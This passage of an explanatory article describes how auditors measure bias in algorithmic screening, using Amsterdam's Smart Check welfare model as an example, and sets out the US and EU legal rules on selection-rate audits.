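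Nobody has tested this explanation in Amsterdam, and there are others. Sennay Ghebreab, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam whose group the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that its members commit more fraud. Investigators might have been fair in choosing whom to investigate but unfair in judging what they found, or the reverse, and the two faults would bias a model in different directions. An auditor therefore can't infer a model's bias from the bias of the people who produced its data, or vice versa, and has to measure both.

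When Amsterdam ended the project, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, regards this as a decision in itself, although the city did not present it as one. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Members of the Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes people on benefits, had opposed the model from the start. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that they had also always considered the existing system discriminatory.

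### When the correct answer is another judgement

Three of the four measures in the comparison of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depend on knowing who really needed investigating. A City of Amsterdam employee looked at each file and decided this, and the city acknowledged that the resulting labels were open to subjective interpretation. If staff don't trust the labels, the city's decision tree directs them to check whether the decision would change if the person's protected attribute were different, instead of measuring errors. In its handbook, the city nevertheless advises that the labels in most datasets can be trusted.

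If the officials who check the flags are prejudiced, they uphold some of the model's mistakes, which are then counted as correct flags. In the first model's results, 177 of the 531 flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were wrong, and officials upheld the other 354. If officials upheld 33 of those flags that they would have dismissed for a Dutch applicant, the true number of wrong flags would be 210, or 39.5% of the total, almost the same as the Dutch figure. So if about one in eleven of the upheld flags was a mistake, the only measure that favoured non-Dutch applicants would no longer do so.

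The problem is worse for systems built only to imitate judges, because their error rates measure only how closely they match those judges. A perfect copy of the St George's panel would have had a false positive rate of zero for every group, and so would a reward model that always agreed with its raters.

An organisation can get round this in several ways, none of them complete.

### Judging the files again without the names

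An auditor can ask new reviewers to judge a random sample of the files. The sample should include both people the model flagged and people it did not. The auditor first removes names, nationalities and anything else that reveals an applicant's group. The auditor also removes the model's score and the earlier decision, because reviewers who know that someone has already flagged a file may look harder for a problem.

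Suppose blind reviewers reject 20% of the flags that officials upheld for non-Dutch applicants and 8% of those upheld for Dutch applicants. This would be good evidence that the original labels were biased, and the auditor could recalculate the error rates using the reviewers' verdicts. If the reviewers rejected 8% for both groups, the labels might still contain mistakes, but those mistakes would be less likely to explain a gap between the groups.

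Having a second person check each decision is no substitute for comparing results across groups. Under the pilot's procedure, an enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application merited investigation, but the officer knew that the model had flagged it. Amsterdam also has a second employee check every decision on a welfare application, according to *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter the city prepared for its council in 2024. A colleague who sees the same name and the first employee's decision may well repeat the mistake.

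Blinding is also hard to do thoroughly. A bank statement may show payments to relatives abroad or purchases at a halal butcher, and removing every such detail could remove evidence the reviewer needs. Reviewers may be prejudiced against something that has to stay in the file, such as a history of debt. A file review also can't reveal what a home visit would have found, so it is least reliable for the people nobody investigated.

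### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes later events show whether a judgement was right. Tax records may confirm that an applicant had undeclared income, or a court may overturn a rejection. A medical school can see which students pass their exams. This evidence is most useful when it does not come from the people whose judgement is in question. A final rejection by the same welfare office gives an auditor little evidence that the investigator was right, because the official who decides has read the investigator's advice.

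Data on later outcomes is also incomplete. Applicants who speak Dutch well or know a lawyer may be more likely to appeal, so counting successful appeals may understate the mistakes made in groups that appeal less. Outcomes are missing for everyone the system didn't select, which is known as the selective labels problem.

An office can fill this last gap by investigating some people at random. After Smart Check ended, the City of Amsterdam planned a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by a specific signal, in the hope of finding out whether bias plays a role. If random checks found errors equally often in two groups, but signals led investigators to one group far more often, that would suggest bias in the signals.

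Random checks must cover many people because serious errors are rare. The Participation Council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. If an office checked 500 people at random from each of two groups and both had that rate, it would expect to find 15 cases in each, but chance could easily produce 12 in one and 18 in the other. The office would have investigated almost 1,000 people who had committed no fraud and still have only a rough comparison. Random selection removes bias in who gets investigated, but investigators' conclusions can still be biased because they are human judgements.

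### Success rates among the people selected

Auditors often have records only of the people an organisation selected. They can still compare how often the selection proved justified in each group, which is known as an outcome test. The reasoning is that if officials need less evidence to investigate people from one group, a smaller share of those investigations will succeed.

Smart Check's first model flagged everyone who scored above 0.56, whatever their nationality. The share of flags that were right, which is a success rate of this kind, was 67% for non-Dutch applicants and 60% for Dutch ones. An auditor who relied on the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the model had set a lower bar for Dutch applicants.

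The test goes wrong because it compares averages, while the bar affects only the people near it. Suppose there are two groups of 200 applicants, and in each group 100 people have a 40% chance of having made a serious error. The other 100 have a 90% chance in group A and a 60% chance in group B. The table shows two invented offices that know these chances exactly.

| | Group A: people investigated | Group A: success rate | Group B: people investigated | Group B: success rate |
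|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair office: investigates anyone above 50% | 100 | 90% | 100 | 60% |
| Unfair office: investigates group A above 30% and group B above 50% | 200 | 65% | 100 | 60% |

The fair office uses the same standard for everyone, but its success rates differ by 30 percentage points because group A contains people who are very likely to have made an error. The outcome test would wrongly indicate discrimination against group B. The unfair office discriminates against group A, but the test again indicates discrimination against group B. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

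The remedy is to compare only borderline cases. In the unfair office, the least suspicious people investigated have a 40% chance in group A and a 60% chance in group B, which shows that group A faces a lower bar. This comparison is easier for a model than for caseworkers, because a model's scores are on record, whereas an auditor has to estimate how close a caseworker's decision was. An auditor of Smart Check could have taken the applications that scored just above 0.56 and compared the success rates by nationality. A difference would mean that the same score represented different levels of risk in different groups.

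Comparing only borderline cases leaves fewer cases to analyse and does not correct biased verdicts. If investigators uphold weak cases against group A, the success rate for its borderline members will rise, and the figures will no longer show that a lower bar was used to select them. The outcome test is therefore most reliable when success is hard to dispute, such as finding a weapon in a bag, and least reliable when success means that a colleague agreed.

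### Comparing who gets selected

The share flagged, or selection rate, is the only one of the four measures that can be calculated without knowing the correct answer for each case. An auditor needs to know only how many people are in each group and how many of them the system flagged. The City of Amsterdam notes in its handbook that errors in the labels don't affect this comparison, and suggests using it when an organisation knows that its historical data are biased. Some legal tests also start from selection rates.

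Comparing rates across groups takes no account of real differences between them. An auditor who treats any gap as unfair has to believe either that the groups are alike in what matters, or that they would be if society had treated them equally. An organisation that forces the rates to match may have to treat two people with similar files differently. This is easier to defend for university places, where the aim may be to widen opportunity, than for fraud investigations, where it could mean investigating more people from one group just to balance the numbers.

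In October 2026, Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that an internal analysis at the Dutch benefits agency UWV had found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others. The social affairs minister, Hans Vijlbrief, called for a thorough investigation. UWV replied that the data and method were not good enough to support conclusions and that a wider study was due later in the year, according to Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026). This raw gap is a strong reason to investigate, whether or not the unit's decisions were correct. Deciding whether it reflects discrimination requires comparing people who broke the same rules in similar circumstances, which again raises the question of who judged the violations.

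Even the basic calculation requires choosing whom to count. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, examined such measures for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She explains in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that they can show the size of a gap but not whether there is a good reason for it or what the reference population should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the people a city investigates have a migration background. If they make up 40% of applicants but 20% of residents, their share of investigations matches their share of applicants but is twice their share of residents. Comparing applicants is the natural way to test the screening, but it would miss a policy that discouraged one group from applying.

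Weerts also criticises developers who simply require a model to select equal shares of each group, because a model can meet that requirement in many ways. A hiring model could find good female candidates it had overlooked, or it could pick women at random until the numbers matched. Both methods would produce the same selection rates, but only the first would serve the purpose of the requirement.

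The decisions that affect people are often made by staff after the model has made its selections. When Smart Check flagged an application, one employee decided whether it merited investigation, another investigated and a third made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. For a similar reason, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency, follows disparities through the whole recruitment process over five years. It also notes that there is little evidence on how such systems behave once they are in use. In a hypothetical case, a model flags 30% of each of two groups, and staff then dismiss half of the flags on one group and a quarter of those on the other. The office investigates 15% of the first group and 22.5% of the second, but an auditor who looked only at the model's flags would report no gap.

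## What the law requires of audits

American regulators have a formula for comparing selection rates, but the federal government is abandoning it. New York City requires some employers to publish the results of such comparisons. European Union law focuses on the data used to train a system, but the relevant duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how officials judge hiring tests. One of the four was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. The guidelines compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group:

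selection-rate ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), officials generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of disparate impact, termed "adverse impact" in the guidelines. Suppose an employer's software invites 30% of black applicants and 45% of white applicants to an interview. The ratio is 30/45, or 0.67, which is below 0.8.

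The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, as these invented cases show.

| Applicants in each group | Invited from each group | Ratio | Could chance easily explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 and 9 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 200 | 60 and 90 | 0.67 | No |
| 5,000 | 2,000 and 2,250 | 0.89 | No |

The guidelines let officials look at results over a longer period or from similar employers when the numbers are too small to be reliable. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant.

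The formula also works poorly when selection is a burden. If an agency investigates 2% of one group and 1% of another, the shares not investigated are 98% and 99%. Their ratio is 0.99, although people in the first group are twice as likely to be investigated.

An employer can defend a hiring test with a low ratio by validating it, for example by showing that scores correlate with important parts of job performance. The employer should also look for an equally valid test with less adverse impact. A preference-learning system is hard to validate because agreement with past recruiters is not evidence about performance. The close match between the St George's program and its selection panel would not have validated the program.

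Officials usually begin with the whole hiring process and examine its parts only if the overall result shows adverse impact. Suppose the software invites 30% of black applicants and 45% of white applicants to interview, but the employer ends up hiring 20% of each group. Officials would normally not examine the software. Applicants it rejected can still challenge it, because the Supreme Court held in Connecticut v. Teal (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a stage that unlawfully excluded people.

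### New York City's hiring audits

The same ratio is central to the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, an employer using such a tool for a job in the city has had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Langley (2026) notes in *NYC Local Law 144* that penalties start at $500. The duty falls on the employer even if another company built the tool. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in a company that did.

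For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The published summary includes the rates, the ratios, the number of people in each category and the number whose category is unknown.

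The median is a poor cutoff for auditing a priority rule that serves only the people at the top. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. Women's rate of scoring above the median is then 0.92 times men's. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, 40 men and 10 women, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

The law sets no pass mark. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the result could support a claim under other discrimination laws. The main pressure on employers is therefore publicity, which depends on their posting the audits.

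New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audit results and notify candidates, but few seem to do so. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8, but this may reflect which employers chose to publish. Employers have considerable discretion over whether the law covers their tool, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that posts nothing is breaking the law, has concluded that its tool isn't covered, or uses no such tool.

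A state audit was harsher about the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A summary from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

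### The EU's rules on training data

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Article 10 requires the developer of such a system to examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article does not prescribe a formula for measuring bias or a maximum gap between groups.

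Some of its other requirements suit learned judgements better than a selection-rate test does. Developers have to address where the data came from, how people labelled them and what the data are supposed to measure. A company that trained a model on recruiters' decisions would have to state whether it treats those decisions as a measure of ability or only as a record of whom the recruiters chose.

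The article also requires data that are sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, particularly of the people on whom the organisation will use it, such as applicants in the case of a hiring system. The requirement does not expressly cover the make-up of the panel that judged the applicants, so a system could learn from an unbalanced panel even if the set of applicants was balanced.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

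Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The exemption would probably cover the kidney studies, but it would not cover a hospital that adopted their weights.

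### Permission to use sensitive data

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Auditors need some of these data to compare groups. Amendments to the EU AI Act added Article 4a, which lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

To use this permission, the developer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developer must also limit reuse of the permitted data, keep them secure and delete them after correcting the bias. Cuatrecasas notes that the permission extends to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, where the bias could cause discrimination or similar harm. The European Commission had proposed a looser test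 of necessity, but the Council and Parliament tightened it.

Article 4a permits this work but does not require it. An organisation that does not want to know whether its system disadvantages a religious minority cannot cite the article as a reason not to check.

### Washington abandons disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law. The EEOC then directed its staff to close most pending disparate-impact investigations by 30 September 2025 and to send complainants letters allowing them to sue, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*.

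In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. It objected that liability regardless of intent pushes employers to consider race to balance their numbers. Defenders of the guidelines can reply that a low ratio only obliges an employer to justify its test. The disagreement is largely about how hard that justification should be. If validation is slow and expensive, an employer may find it easier to consider race to balance its numbers, which is what the Office objected to.

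The opinion would make it much easier for employers to justify a practice. They would need to show only that it rationally serves a "valid business purpose", according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). The person suing would have to identify the specific practice that caused the gap and an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. For a model that copies recruiters, the 1978 guidelines require the employer to have evidence that the model's scores relate to the job. Under the opinion, the employer could argue that screening applicants as its experienced staff did is a rational way to save time.

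The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations on 31 July 2026, but the EEOC's version was still valid afterwards, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its version, effective January 2027. The proposed rescission went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Anyone relying on the four-fifths guideline after 2026 will need to check whether the rescission has taken effect.

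### What courts and states can still do

Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and a Justice Department opinion cannot repeal it. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the opinion does not bind courts. Private lawsuits and state-law claims also survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

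Mobley v. Workday concerns software that many employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that the software discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed against Workday, the software's developer, as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

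States can also go further than federal law. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected attribute. An employer operating in several states may therefore still need to test its tools. However, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion has complicated the decision whether to test.

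### A perfect ratio can conceal a copied prejudice

A selection-rate test can miss prejudice that affects only some members of a group. Suppose recruiters avoided hiring mothers but willingly hired fathers and women without children. Here are invented results for a model trained on their decisions.

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| With children | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Without children | 15 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
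| Total | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is exactly 1, but a mother's chance of selection is a third of a father's. New York's audit would also miss this, because it combines sex with race but not with parenthood. A paired test that mentioned children in one of two otherwise identical applications would reveal the penalty if the model responded to that mention.

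Selection rates can also be equal when a whole group has been penalised. If women's applications were stronger, an unprejudiced panel might select 45% of the women and 30% of the men. A panel that deducted points from every woman could bring the women's rate down to 30%, and a model that copied this panel would have a ratio of 1. An auditor can detect the penalty by changing only the applicant's sex and checking whether the result changes, or by comparing men and women with similar qualifications, but neither the four-fifths guideline nor Local Law 144 requires these tests.

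The federal guidelines and New York's audit both cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability, so a rule could reject every disabled applicant and still meet either standard.

### Reward models mostly fall outside these laws

A reward model that compares two drafts of a condolence letter does not hire or reject anyone, so there is no selection rate to calculate. But developers use its scores to train a chatbot, which an employer may later use to screen CVs. New York's law would require an audit of that screening tool if it met the law's definition. The audit might reveal a gap between groups, but the employer would not have to trace it to the reward model or to the raters' choices.

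The EU's high-risk rules also depend mainly on what a system is for. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to document their training data, including any methods they used to detect identifiable biases, and give this documentation to regulators on request. They do not have to publish it or report how well their reward models match the preferences of different groups. A law aimed at reward models would need different measures, such as agreement rates by group or the results of paired tests.

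### Finding out who belongs to which group

An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, as the Commission for Racial Equality recognised at St George's. The 1978 guidelines tell employers to keep records of how their tests affect each race and sex. If an employer has no such records and employs unusually few people from a group, officials may infer that its selection process has an adverse impact, so failing to collect the data does not necessarily protect the employer.

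The EEOC (2026) has proposed, by a 2–1 vote, to abolish the workforce reports that many employers file on the race and sex of their staff. Commissioner Kotagal, who opposed the proposal, argued that investigations, validation studies and employers' own assessments all need demographic data, according to Seyfarth. The reports count employees, not applicants, so they cannot show selection rates, but they help investigators decide where to look. Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* explains that Colorado will require employers to report the same information to the state from July 2027, even if the federal requirement ends.

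Guessing a missing attribute from a name or address is common, but New York City does not accept inferred data in its required audits. The rule avoids having an algorithm assign people to the wrong group. It also means that if most applicants decline to state their race, the published ratios describe only the minority who answered, and they may not be typical.

### How auditors get access

Under New York's law, the employer chooses the auditor and provides the data, or relies on an audit that the tool's developer arranged. This gives auditors access to confidential results, but also a reason to keep the client happy. Public regulators can have stronger powers. According to Cuatrecasas, the amended AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to request information and inspect sites when it supervises systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

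People without such powers have relied on insiders, as Collier did, or on users, as Agan's team did with Facebook. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained Amsterdam's welfare model through a public records request, audited it from group totals without seeing any applicant's record.

Totals are enough to calculate a selection-rate ratio or a false positive rate, provided they include the number of people in each group. They are less useful for investigating an unexpected result. If the totals suggest that the model treats mothers badly, the auditor has to write another test and ask the organisation to run it, and the organisation may refuse if the group is so small that the result could identify someone. An auditor who works from totals should therefore agree in advance on the right to have further tests run, and on a way to check that the organisation ran them correctly, such as having a third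 party repeat a few on the original records.
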